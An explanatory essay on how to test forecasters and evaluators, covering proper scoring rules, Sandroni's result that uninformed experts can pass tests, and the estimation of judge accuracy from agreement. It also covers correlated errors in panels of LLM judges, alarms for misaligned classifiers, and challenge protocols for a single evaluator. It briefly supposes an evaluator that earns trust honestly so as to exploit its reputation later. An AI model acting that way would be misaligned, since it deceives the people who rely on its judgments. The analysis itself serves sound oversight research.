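Some evaluators give probabilities instead of verdicts. For example, a forecaster might tell the housing company's agent that there is a 70% chance of rain on the day its workmen plan to open a roof. If the day stays dry, he wasn't necessarily wrong, because his forecast left a 30% chance of that. The agent can only judge him on a long record, and he may choose his forecasts to make that record look good.

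### Calibration and the Brier score

An obvious check is whether a forecaster's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it rained on about 70% of the days when he said 70%, and the same holds for every other figure he uses, his forecasts are *calibrated*. But calibrated forecasts can be useless. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to open a roof.

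The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, tells them apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Let $c_s$ be the forecast for day *s*, let $a_s$ be 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, and let $\bar a(c_s)$ be the share of wet days among all the days that got the same forecast. Over *t* days, the score splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s}(c_s-a_s)^2}_{\text{Brier score}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s}(c_s-\bar a(c_s))^2}_{\text{calibration score}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s}(a_s-\bar a(c_s))^2}_{\text{refinement score}}$$

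The refinement score measures how much the forecaster mixes wet and dry days under the same forecast. Lower is better for all three.

| Forecast before wet days / dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0% / 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is always wrong and yet perfectly informative, like the "opposite" panel on the alien planet. Foster and Hart show that the agent can correct such errors itself by replacing each forecast with the share of wet days among the earlier days that got the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score, whatever the weather. The agent can't repair poor refinement this way, because sorting wet days from dry ones requires knowledge of the weather. Foster and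 Hart conclude that experts should be tested on their Brier score, not on calibration alone.

An agent still needs something to compare a Brier score with. If rain is as random as a coin toss, nobody can keep a long-run score below about 0.25, while in a desert anyone can score close to 0 by forecasting a 0% chance of rain every day.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

The Brier score also gives the forecaster no reason to misstate his belief. Suppose he believes that the chance of rain is *p* and states *c*. The penalty he expects is

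$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *c* = *p*. If he believes 70%, he expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100%. With a penalty equal to the plain difference between forecast and outcome, he would expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for saying 100%, so he would do better to exaggerate.

A scoring rule is *proper* if, as with the Brier score, forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating something other than their real belief. It is *strictly* proper if stating anything else makes their expected score worse. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision made on a forecast creates a proper rule. Suppose that postponing a job costs the company 300 and rain on an open roof costs it 1,000. The agent then postpones whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30%, and the company's cost serves as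 the forecaster's penalty. This rule is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 40% and 90% lead to the same decision.

They also prove that an agent acting on calibrated forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning that knowing how often it rained at each forecast value would not have led it to a better choice for those days. Calibrated forecasts are therefore safe to use, but not necessarily valuable. If it rains every other day, an agent relying on a forecaster who always says 50% postpones every job, which costs 300 a day. With a perfect forecaster, the cost averages 150 a day.

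### Calibration without any knowledge

A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated only where it rains on half the days. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated anywhere, as long as he picks his forecasts partly at random.

The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent could otherwise predict his forecasts. Suppose it rains whenever he gives a chance of rain below 50% and stays sunny whenever he gives 50% or more. Every figure he uses is at least 50 points from the observed frequency, so his calibration score never falls below 0.25. If he chooses his forecast at random, the weather can depend on his method and his past forecasts but not on today's draw.

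Foster and Hart later published an especially simple method in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022). Suppose a forecaster uses only multiples of 10%, and for each figure keeps a running total of the wet days minus the number he predicted. On his 60% days, it has rained on two more days than he predicted, and on his 70% days, on one fewer. He now chooses at random, saying 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. A wet day would make the 60% record worse or the 70% record better, depending on which figure he said, and a dry day would do the reverse. Because the 60% error is twice as large but he says 60% half as often, the expected worsening of one record and the expected improvement of the other nearly cancel, whether or not it rains.

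If the total for some percentage is exactly zero, he can forecast that percentage. Otherwise he can always find such a neighbouring pair, because the total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive. So even if he never looks at the sky before forecasting, his errors grow much more slowly than the number of days.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves that the guarantee needs at most *N*³ days to bring the expected average gap between forecast and frequency down to 1/*N*. Reaching a gap of ten percentage points therefore takes at most 1,000 days, and five points at most 8,000. He also recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review, on the ground that the result "cannot be true".

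### Why a better test does not help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, shows that an evaluator can fake a pass on calibration and on many other tests. His result covers any test that takes the forecasts and the outcomes, returns a pass or a fail, and reliably passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities.

For example, suppose a man claims to know the probability that each of a company's 20 buildings will have the first leak of the winter. The agent asks him to name the least likely building and fails him if that one leaks first. The least likely of 20 buildings has at most a 1 in 20 chance, so a true expert passes with probability at least 95%. But an impostor who picks a building at random also passes with probability 95%, whichever building leaks first.

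Sandroni's argument for the general case runs as follows.

1. The agent wants a test that a true expert passes with a probability of at least, say, 95%, whatever process produces the weather.
2. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary "rainmaker" (Hart's word) who chooses the weather, possibly at random, and wants the forecaster to fail.
3. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could work out the true probability of rain each day and announce it. He would then be a true expert and would pass with a probability of at least 95%. So for every strategy of the rainmaker there is a reply that passes.
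4. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games with finitely many strategies in which both players may randomise. If a player can secure 95% whenever he knows his opponent's strategy, he also has a single random strategy that secures 95% without knowing it.
5. That strategy works against every rainmaker, including one who has simply fixed a sequence of wet and dry days in advance. The ignorant forecaster therefore passes with a probability of at least 95% on every possible sequence.

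The surprising step is the fourth. As Hart notes, "for each there is one" does not normally imply "there is one for all": every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. The step is valid here because the players can randomise. (Where the number of strategies is infinite, Sandroni uses a later version of the theorem by Ky Fan, and the impostor may fall short of 95% by an amount as small as he likes.)

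A test is *manipulable* if an uninformed expert can be nearly sure of passing it in this way. In 2008 Shmaya extended the result to tests that require an infinite record, with only a technical condition on their form.

The theorem proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show how to find it. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. The impostor must also know which test he faces, since no single strategy passes all of them. But for tests that use only the forecasts actually made, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) prove in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that choosing one at random doesn't protect the agent if the impostor knows the odds.

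Setting a pass mark on the Brier score doesn't solve the problem either, because any mark strict enough to catch impostors also fails some true experts. With a mark of 0.20, an expert fails wherever the chance of rain is 50% every day, because even he scores 0.25 there. If the agent loosens the mark to 0.25 to let him pass, anyone who says 50% every day passes everywhere.

### Demanding the whole theory in advance

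One option is to ask the forecaster for more than daily forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni have him state his entire theory on the first day, giving a probability of rain after every possible sequence of earlier weather. For 30 days, that is more than a billion probabilities, almost all for sequences that will never occur.

Their test starts from an infinite list of weather sequences, chosen so that any finite record is the beginning of at least one of them. For each listed sequence, the agent marks every sequence that matches it for a long time and then differs from it. Requiring a longer match lowers the probability of the marked sequences under the forecaster's theory, so the agent requires matches long enough that all the marked sequences together have a probability below, say, 1%. It then rejects the theory if the actual weather is one of the marked sequences, so a true expert has less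 than a 1% chance of failing.

An impostor can still draw his theory at random. But the marked regions for all his theories surround the same listed sequences and differ only in size. So some weather lies inside the marked regions of nearly every theory he might draw, and he almost certainly fails if that weather occurs.

This protection is weak because it guarantees only that such weather exists. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to meet it. If he can name a few processes that might be producing the weather, he can choose his theories so that he very probably passes under each of them. They also prove that a test is manipulable, even when the tester sees the whole theory, if it can settle every pass after a finite number of days. The agent may therefore catch an impostor on some particular day, but it can never finally clear him, however many days it waits.

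### Assuming something about the weather

Suppose the agent already knows that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, but doesn't know what that chance is. On the first day, it asks the forecaster for the figure. After 1,000 days, the observed share of wet days will be within about 3 percentage points of the true chance 95% of the time, so the agent passes the forecaster if his figure is that close to the observed share. An impostor who picks a figure at random has about a 6% chance of passing.

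Sandroni's argument fails here because the forecaster no longer has a permitted reply to every rainmaker. If the rainmaker tosses a coin to choose between a climate with a 20% chance of rain each day and one with an 80% chance, the right forecast starts at 50% and changes as the forecaster sees each day's weather, but the rules allow only one fixed figure.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, study *exchangeable* processes, in which the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect the probability of a record. These include the coin toss between climates. If the agent must accept all exchangeable processes, every test on a finite record is manipulable again, however long the record. They construct a test that works for these processes, but it needs an infinite record.

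An assumption strong enough to expose impostors can also lead the agent to reject an honest expert. If the climate does change in the second year, the agent will fail the forecaster who correctly predicted the change.

### Comparing several experts

With two forecasters, the agent can test which is better informed without deciding whether either is a true expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed such a test in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008). For each forecaster, the agent multiplies together the probabilities the forecaster gave to what actually happened, then compares the two products. Kavaler and Smorodinsky summarise the result in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019). If one forecaster knows the true process, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to the true expert's.

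In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Feinberg and Stewart describe a *cross-calibration* test, which groups days by the pair of forecasts made. In the place where it rains every other day, the agent would look separately at the days when one man said 100% and the other said 50%. It rained on all of them, so the man who said 50% fails the test, although he was perfectly calibrated on his own. A true expert passes whatever his rivals do. When a true expert is present, an ignorant forecaster can pass only under a set of processes that is small in a topological sense.

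Both results need a true expert among the candidates. Without one, the agent can learn only which candidate is less bad. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin with one forecaster who always gives heads a 60% chance and another who always gives it 10%. Their test ranks each forecaster by dividing his product by the sum of the two products. After five heads and five tails, the forecaster who says 60% would have a rank of 0.993, even though the true chance is 50%. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in a separate paper that two ignorant experts can even both pass a comparative test.

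The agent should also collect everyone's forecasts at the same time. Otherwise, a rival who hears the expert's forecast first can apply Foster and Hart's correction to it and present the result as a forecast. In the earlier table, the forecaster who says 75% and 25% has a Brier score of 0.0625. A rival who only corrected those figures would score close to 0 over time. The rival's forecasts would be more accurate, but that advantage would disappear if the agent dismissed the expert.

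Comparison is harder when the agent sees only some of the outcomes. If the company hires one of two roofers, it never learns how the other would have done. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies an observer who tests whether a decision-maker or a competing adviser is better informed. The observer sees the result of the adviser's recommendation only if the decision-maker chose the same option. A decision-maker who wants to pass the test may therefore make choices that are bad for everyone else. Babichenko proves that, when there are two options, no test based on scores can both identify who is better informed and secure more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would bring.

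### Contracts that an impostor would refuse

The agent could instead offer terms that only an informed person would accept, such as a fee for the forecast and a larger penalty if the forecast fails the test. This doesn't work with a manipulable test, because an impostor would also accept the terms, knowing he will probably pass.

In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) restate an earlier impossibility result by Olszewski and Sandroni for such contracts. If an expert can't learn anything after signing, every impostor would accept any contract that every expert would accept. This is because some honest expert may be almost undecided, and terms generous enough for him are also generous enough for an undecided impostor.

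They get around this problem by defining an expert as someone who knows how to find out. Suppose a new roof coating has either a 75% or a 25% chance of surviving the winter. A small trial on another roof points to the right figure three times in four, and only an expert can run one. In their contract, the agent pays the candidate a fee, asks which outcome he considers least likely, and fines him if it happens. In this example, the fee is 450, the fine is 1,000 and the trial costs 50.

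An impostor who thinks the two figures equally likely has a 1/2 chance of paying the fine, so he expects to lose 50 and refuses. An expert with the same opinion runs the trial and names the outcome that it suggests is less likely. This cuts his chance of paying the fine to 3/8, and he expects to gain 450 − 375 − 50 = 25. Experts who already think one figure is clearly more likely can accept without a trial.

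Unfortunately, impostors who lean clearly one way can also expect to profit. A man who is 90% sure that the coating is the good kind puts his risk at 0.3 and expects to make 150, even if he has no reason for his confidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert fails to deter impostors with certain beliefs. To set the fine, the agent also has to know roughly what learning costs and how much it helps.

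In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) propose a contract that pays each of two experts the amount by which his Brier score beats his rival's, plus a small bonus. No forecast can be expected to score better than the true probabilities, so an expert who knows them expects to earn at least the bonus. An ignorant expert refuses the contract if he judges it by its worst case, in which his rival knows the true probabilities. The scheme needs only one event to score the forecasts. But it relies on impostors being very cautious, and two impostors who agree to give the same forecast can each collect the bonus.

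### Limiting the harm instead

In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Pęski observe that researchers who study how to test experts don't say what anyone gains from learning whether an expert is genuine. The housing company wants dry roofs, so an impostor whose forecasts do no damage is a minor problem for it.

In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya design a test for an agent that already has a theory of its own. The test compares the agent's theory with the evaluator's by how much probability each gave to what happened. A true theory is guaranteed to pass, and a false one can pass only when adopting it in place of the agent's own would cause no substantial harm. This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, since an impostor may still pass.

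This protects the agent less if its own starting theory of the weather is poor, because a forecaster can be harmless by that standard and still be worth very little. Echenique and Shmaya also find that, in some versions, many people with different starting theories who each apply such a test will collectively reject most theories, true or false.

This is probably the most useful of the replies for an agent that has a reasonable fallback, such as the local average for rain. It requires no second expert and no assumptions about how the weather arises, and it measures the forecaster against what the agent would have done without him.

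### Where the impossibility stops

Sandroni's theorem applies when the agent has a single sequence of outcomes and assumes nothing about it. It also requires the agent to promise to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, even if those are 50% every day and useless.

In a test on a reference set, like the 200 stripped roofs, the agent can fail an inspector who says "50%" about every roof, even if he sincerely means it. Each roof was good or bad before he arrived, and he claims to be able to see which. The agent can also pick the roofs at random and shuffle them. It then knows how the sequence of answers came about, and an inspector who hasn't looked can do no better than guess. The inspector in the example judged 160 of the 200 correctly. Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

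Many forecasting records lie between these cases. Forecasts on a few hundred unrelated questions resemble the roofs, if the agent chose the questions and is willing to turn away experts who can't beat a simple average. Fifty forecasts about the same storm are closer to a single observation, because one lucky guess about its path could make all of them right. Even a record that nobody could have faked shows only that the evaluator can judge well, not that it will stay honest, because an evaluator that plans to exploit its reputation later has good reason to earn it honestly first.

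## What can be learned about an evaluator when nobody knows the right answers?

Suppose the housing company can't strip any roofs and has to pay its roofers before the next heavy rain. Its agent has no right answers to test an inspector against, but it can send several inspectors to the same roofs and compare their verdicts.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Three inspectors judge the same few thousand roofs without talking to each other. Inspectors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the roofs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. For simplicity, assume that each inspector is equally accurate on good and bad roofs, so one number describes his accuracy. Assume also that their errors are conditionally independent (unrelated, given the roof's actual condition).

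Two inspectors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their agreement rate is

$$a_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\quad\Rightarrow\quad 2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)=J_1J_2$$

Here *J* is Youden's *J* from the correction for raw scores, which equals 2*p* − 1 when sensitivity and specificity are the same. The three agreement rates give *J*₁*J*₂ = 0.48, *J*₁*J*₃ = 0.32 and *J*₂*J*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only inspector 1:

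$$J_1^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64\quad\Rightarrow\quad J_1=0.8,\quad p_1=0.9$$

The same steps give 80% for inspector 2 and 70% for inspector 3, so the agent has measured all three without knowing the condition of any roof.

The equation also has the solution *J*₁ = −0.8, so inspectors who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three do. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) note in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* that two mirror-image solutions remain even when errors are independent. The agent therefore has to assume that the inspectors do better than chance, or learn it from outside evidence. A few checks can be enough. If the agent checks three roofs and finds that inspector 1 was right about all of them, that result is 729 times more likely with an accuracy of 90% than with 10%.

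Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave the general method. They studied errors in patient records, where nobody could look up the true answer. Their model has separate error rates for each kind of item and allows more than two possible answers. With three evaluators and a yes-or-no question, there are seven unknowns: each evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of items that are good. The frequencies of the eight possible vote patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are independent, which is just enough to find the seven unknowns.

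The algorithm goes back and forth between the answers and the error rates:

1. Guess the right answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each evaluator's error rates as if the guesses were true.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the more accurate evaluators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This also gives a probability for each item. Suppose inspector 1 approves a roof and the other two reject it. Starting from even odds, the odds that the roof is good are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96, which is a probability of about 49%. A majority vote would reject the roof, but the calculation gives it a nearly even chance of being good, because inspector 1's approval carries nearly as much weight as the other two rejections combined.

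Agreement gives less information per roof than known answers do. With 1,000 roofs and only agreement to go on, the 95% interval for inspector 1's accuracy runs from about 85% to 95%. If the agent knew the condition of those roofs, the interval would run from 88% to 92%. The agent would need about seven times as many roofs to get the same precision from agreement alone.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

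Suppose inspectors 1 and 2 learned the trade from the same man, who never taught them to look for a certain fault. They are still right 90% and 80% of the time, but they are both wrong on 6% of roofs instead of 2%. The rate at which they agree with each other rises to 82%, while how often each agrees with inspector 3 stays the same.

| Inspector | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 1 and 2 share errors |
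|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 67% |

The agent will overestimate the accuracy of inspectors 1 and 2, who share mistakes, and underestimate the accuracy of inspector 3, who makes his mistakes independently. The effect on single roofs is bigger. If inspectors 1 and 2 approve a roof that inspector 3 rejects, the agent will calculate a 98.5% probability that the roof is good, when the correct figure is about 84%.

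The problem doesn't show in the three agreement rates, because three equations in three unknowns nearly always have a solution. If the agreement between 1 and 2 rose above 87.5%, inspector 1's estimated accuracy would pass 100%, which would be a clue. A fourth inspector helps because there are then six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies. If errors are independent, *J*₁*J*₂ × *J*₃*J*₄ must equal *J*₁*J*₃ × *J*₂*J*₄. If the fourth inspector is right 75% of the time, both products are 0.096 when no inspectors share errors, but the first is 0.128 when inspectors 1 and 2 share them.

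But adding inspectors doesn't help if they all share the same source of error. Suppose they all judge from one photograph of each roof instead of climbing the ladder, and the photograph gives the right impression 75% of the time. They read the photograph correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, exactly as in the first example, and a fourth inspector with the same photographs would pass the check above. Yet the agent has measured how well they read photographs, and they are right about the roofs only 70%, 65% and 60% of the time.

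### How often do language models err together?

An agent that uses several LLM judges may find that they make the same mistakes, because models from different companies learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

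The questions probably explain part of this. If one wrong option is tempting, people who have never met will choose it too, so they will agree more often than if they had chosen at random. But a question that misleads every judge still breaks the conditional independence that Dawid and Skene's method assumes, just as a shared teacher does.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. An agent could easily avoid such pairs, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. If that pattern continues, better judges will be less independent of each other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so an agent can't always tell from the model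 and company names which judges are copies.

Shared errors also distort grades when an agent uses one model as the judge and treats its answers as the key for grading others. When the judge and a graded model make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. In Kim and colleagues' data, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those related to it. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks on questions that they got right and the judge got wrong.

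#### How many opinions is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. For each pair of judges, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which averaged φ = 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent judges that the panel of *k* is worth:

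$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

However many judges with this correlation the agent adds, the figure can't rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72% of the items. Judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges, so an agent that treated them as practically certain would be wrong about one time in eleven.

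Kohli chose a third of the items because the human annotators disagreed strongly about them, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible readings. This ambiguity can't explain the whole result. The number of effective votes was between 2.0 and 2.5 on all four tasks, including one where the panel was far more accurate. Kohli also grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and that disagreement accounted for at most about a third of the gap on any dataset. But this check would miss any items that are hard for models and not for people.

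Other studies have also found that AI evaluators share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Ignoring this overlap changed the study's conclusions. The analysis found a significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 comparisons when it counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when it counted each comparison once. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probability forecasts for 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some correlation is expected in both groups, because any two forecasters will miss a surprising event together.

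#### Does voting or reweighting help?

On questions about Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone did not show which one. Kohli's panels also did no better than their best member, apart from a lead of 0.2 points on one dataset. These comparisons slightly understate the value of voting, because an agent without the right answers doesn't know which judge is best, and a panel at least protects it from relying on the worst.

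In Kohli's tests, neither Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which is supposed to find the best judges, nor a simpler weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with weights based on the right answers.

Some researchers model the dependence between judges instead of assuming there is none. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses a model from the physics of magnets, in which each pair of judges can have its own tendency to vote alike. Kohli cites a related method, CARE, that reduced errors in the combined verdicts by up to 25%. These methods can correct for two judges who agree suspiciously often, but they can't help in the photograph example either, because the votes there are the same whether the inspectors are good or poor.

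If the agent can afford a few known answers after all, it should spend some on items where the judges agree. In the example with the shared teacher, the estimated accuracies imply that inspectors 1 and 2 are both wrong on 0.7% of the roofs where they agree. The true figure is 7.3%. Checking 100 of those roofs would turn up about seven shared mistakes where the agent expected one at most. (A payment scheme that rewards agreement has the same weakness, and gives evaluators a motive to exploit it.)

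### What disagreement proves by itself

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes the view that LLM judges have too much in common to be assumed independent. Without that assumption, the agent can calculate only a range of possible values for each judge's accuracy.

For example, the three inspectors disagree on 26%, 34% and 38% of the roofs, depending on the pair. Whenever their verdicts are split, one inspector differs from the other two, so that roof is counted in two of the three figures. The verdicts are therefore split on half the sum of those figures, or 49% of the roofs. At least one inspector is wrong about each of these roofs, so their error rates add up to at least 49%, and their average accuracy is at most about 84%. This upper limit holds however much the inspectors influence each other. There is no useful lower limit, because they could all be wrong about every roof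 on which they agree.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns this kind of reasoning into an alarm. The agent sets a minimum standard, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of right answers would let all the judges meet it. Suppose each inspector must be right about more than half of the good roofs and more than half of the bad ones. Inspector A approves 90 of 100 roofs, and inspector B approves 30 of the same 100. The agent doesn't know how many of the roofs are good, so it tries every number from 0 to 100.

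- If 80 or fewer are good, A has approved at least half of the bad ones. With 80 good roofs, for example, at least 10 of his 90 approvals went to the 20 bad roofs.
- If 60 or more are good, B has approved at most half of them, because he approved only 30 roofs in all.

Every number from 0 to 100 falls under at least one of these, so somebody has failed the standard whatever the truth is.

The alarm can't go off by mistake as long as every roof is either good or bad. The agent checks every possible answer key, including the correct one. The alarm goes off only if the agent finds no key on which both inspectors meet the standard, so it can't go off if they both meet the standard on the correct key.

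The alarm doesn't show which evaluator failed, because that depends on how many roofs are good. If 90 are good, B failed; if 20 are good, A failed; and if 70 are good, both failed. Outside knowledge can narrow this down. For example, an agent that knows at least 85 of the roofs are good can conclude that B failed.

The alarm also can't detect an error that A and B share. If they approve the same 60 roofs, it won't go off even if all 60 have rotten boards, because both men would be perfect under an answer key that lists exactly those roofs as good. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough judges that a few of them failing is more likely than all of them failing at once. The measurements above suggest that adding more language models gives less of this protection than one would expect from their number.

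This version of the alarm uses only the total number of each verdict, so it misses some contradictions. If A and B each approve 50 of 100 roofs but never the same one, their totals match and the alarm doesn't go off. Comparing the verdicts roof by roof shows that they disagree every time. Exactly one of them is right about each roof, so at most one of them can be right about more than half the roofs. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the equations for such pairwise comparisons.

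#### The example of 25 comparisons

Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbots' answers and choose "a", "b" or a tie. One grader is GPT-4 and the other is the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. Votes by human experts serve as the right answers, which are "a" for 4 items, "b" for 14 and a tie for 7.

| Grader | Verdicts given: a / b / tie | Right on the 4 "a" items | Right on the 14 "b" items | Right on the 7 ties |
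|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench authors | 5 / 10 / 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 4 / 18 / 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

(The first of the two papers has the captions of its two tables swapped. The sequel's list of individual verdicts shows which grader is which, though it differs from these counts in a few places.)

Neither grader is right more than half the time on all three kinds of item. According to Corrada-Emmanuel, the alarm proves this without the experts' votes, because no answer key would put both graders above 50% on every label. The sequel lowers the 50% figure to 46%.

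These claims don't follow from the published counts. If GPT-4's verdicts are used as the answer key, GPT-4 is right every time, and the MT-Bench authors are right on 3 of 4 "a" items, 10 of 18 "b" items and all 3 ties. Both graders are then above 50% on every label, so a correctly built alarm would not go off.

The alarm does go off at a stricter standard, which requires each grader to be right on at least 70% of every kind of item. GPT-4 gave only 4 verdicts of "a", so there can be at most 5 such items, since 4 is less than 70% of 6. By the same reasoning, the authors' 10 verdicts of "b" allow at most 14 "b" items, and GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 ties. These limits allow at most 23 items, but the test had 25, so no answer key fits and at least one grader is below 70% on at least one kind of item.

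The conclusion is correct but weak. GPT-4 was right on 14% of the ties when measured against the experts, but the totals can prove only that at least one grader was right less than about two-thirds of the time on at least one label. The alarm still takes little effort to run, and it suits an agent that wants to catch gross failures among judges who differ a lot.

There may also be no valid answer key. Human experts agree on about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and perhaps neither answer is better in some pairs. An alarm then means that no key fits the judges, which may not be their fault. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating any proposed key as one more judge and checking whether it sets off the alarm. He also wants researchers who build answer keys from the votes of disagreeing experts to report how accurate those experts could be.

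### Setting challenges for a single evaluator

Comparing verdicts requires at least two evaluators. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which questions only one. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic procedures in which someone proves they know a secret, without revealing it, by answering random challenges.

The procedure needs a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria, and it assumes some rule for combining the answers into a label. In de Wynter's first experiment, the items are strings of zeros and ones, and the rubric has three criteria:

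- The string has an even number of ones.
- It starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both.
- It has more than five ones.

The right label is 1 if at least two of the criteria hold. For each item, the test runs as follows.

1. The evaluator gives a label and produces a second item that it claims is similar to the first. It can't change this item afterwards.
2. The verifier chooses one of two challenges at random.
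3. In one challenge, the verifier checks that the two items give the same answers to all the criteria. In the other, it breaks compound criteria into their parts and checks that the items match part by part.
4. If the evaluator fails, the test on that item ends. If it passes, another round begins, up to a fixed number, which was three in the experiments.

The part-by-part challenge catches final answers that match for the wrong reason. For example, a string that starts with a zero and lacks 10101 satisfies the second criterion, and so does one that starts with a one and contains 10101, even though the two strings differ on both parts.

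The result is a success rate, the share of items on which the evaluator passes every round. De Wynter compared the evaluator's success rates on a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. A second experiment used chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data, and GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier, with different instructions for each role.

| Evaluator and material | Success rate, known task | Success rate, unknown task | Accuracy of its labels, known task | Accuracy of its labels, unknown task |
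|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, strings | 100% | 4.8% | 62.2% | 54.2% |
| o3-mini, strings | 81.3% | 28.0% | 99.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1, West Frisian | 86–88% | 1.2–1.4% | 76.3% | 51.5% |

The gaps in success rate are large, and finding them didn't require the right labels. But a high success rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the first row, the decision tree, a simple program that sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, had a perfect success rate on a task where it mislabelled 38% of the items. The items were split evenly between two labels, so guessing would have mislabelled 50%.

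This can happen because both challenges test answers only against the criteria, not the label. Suppose an evaluator reads all three criteria correctly but believes that a string must meet all three to get the label 1. It can produce a properly similar string every time and pass every round, while mislabelling every string that meets exactly two criteria. De Wynter writes that low accuracy with a high success rate indicates an uninformed evaluator, but an agent without the right answers can't measure accuracy.

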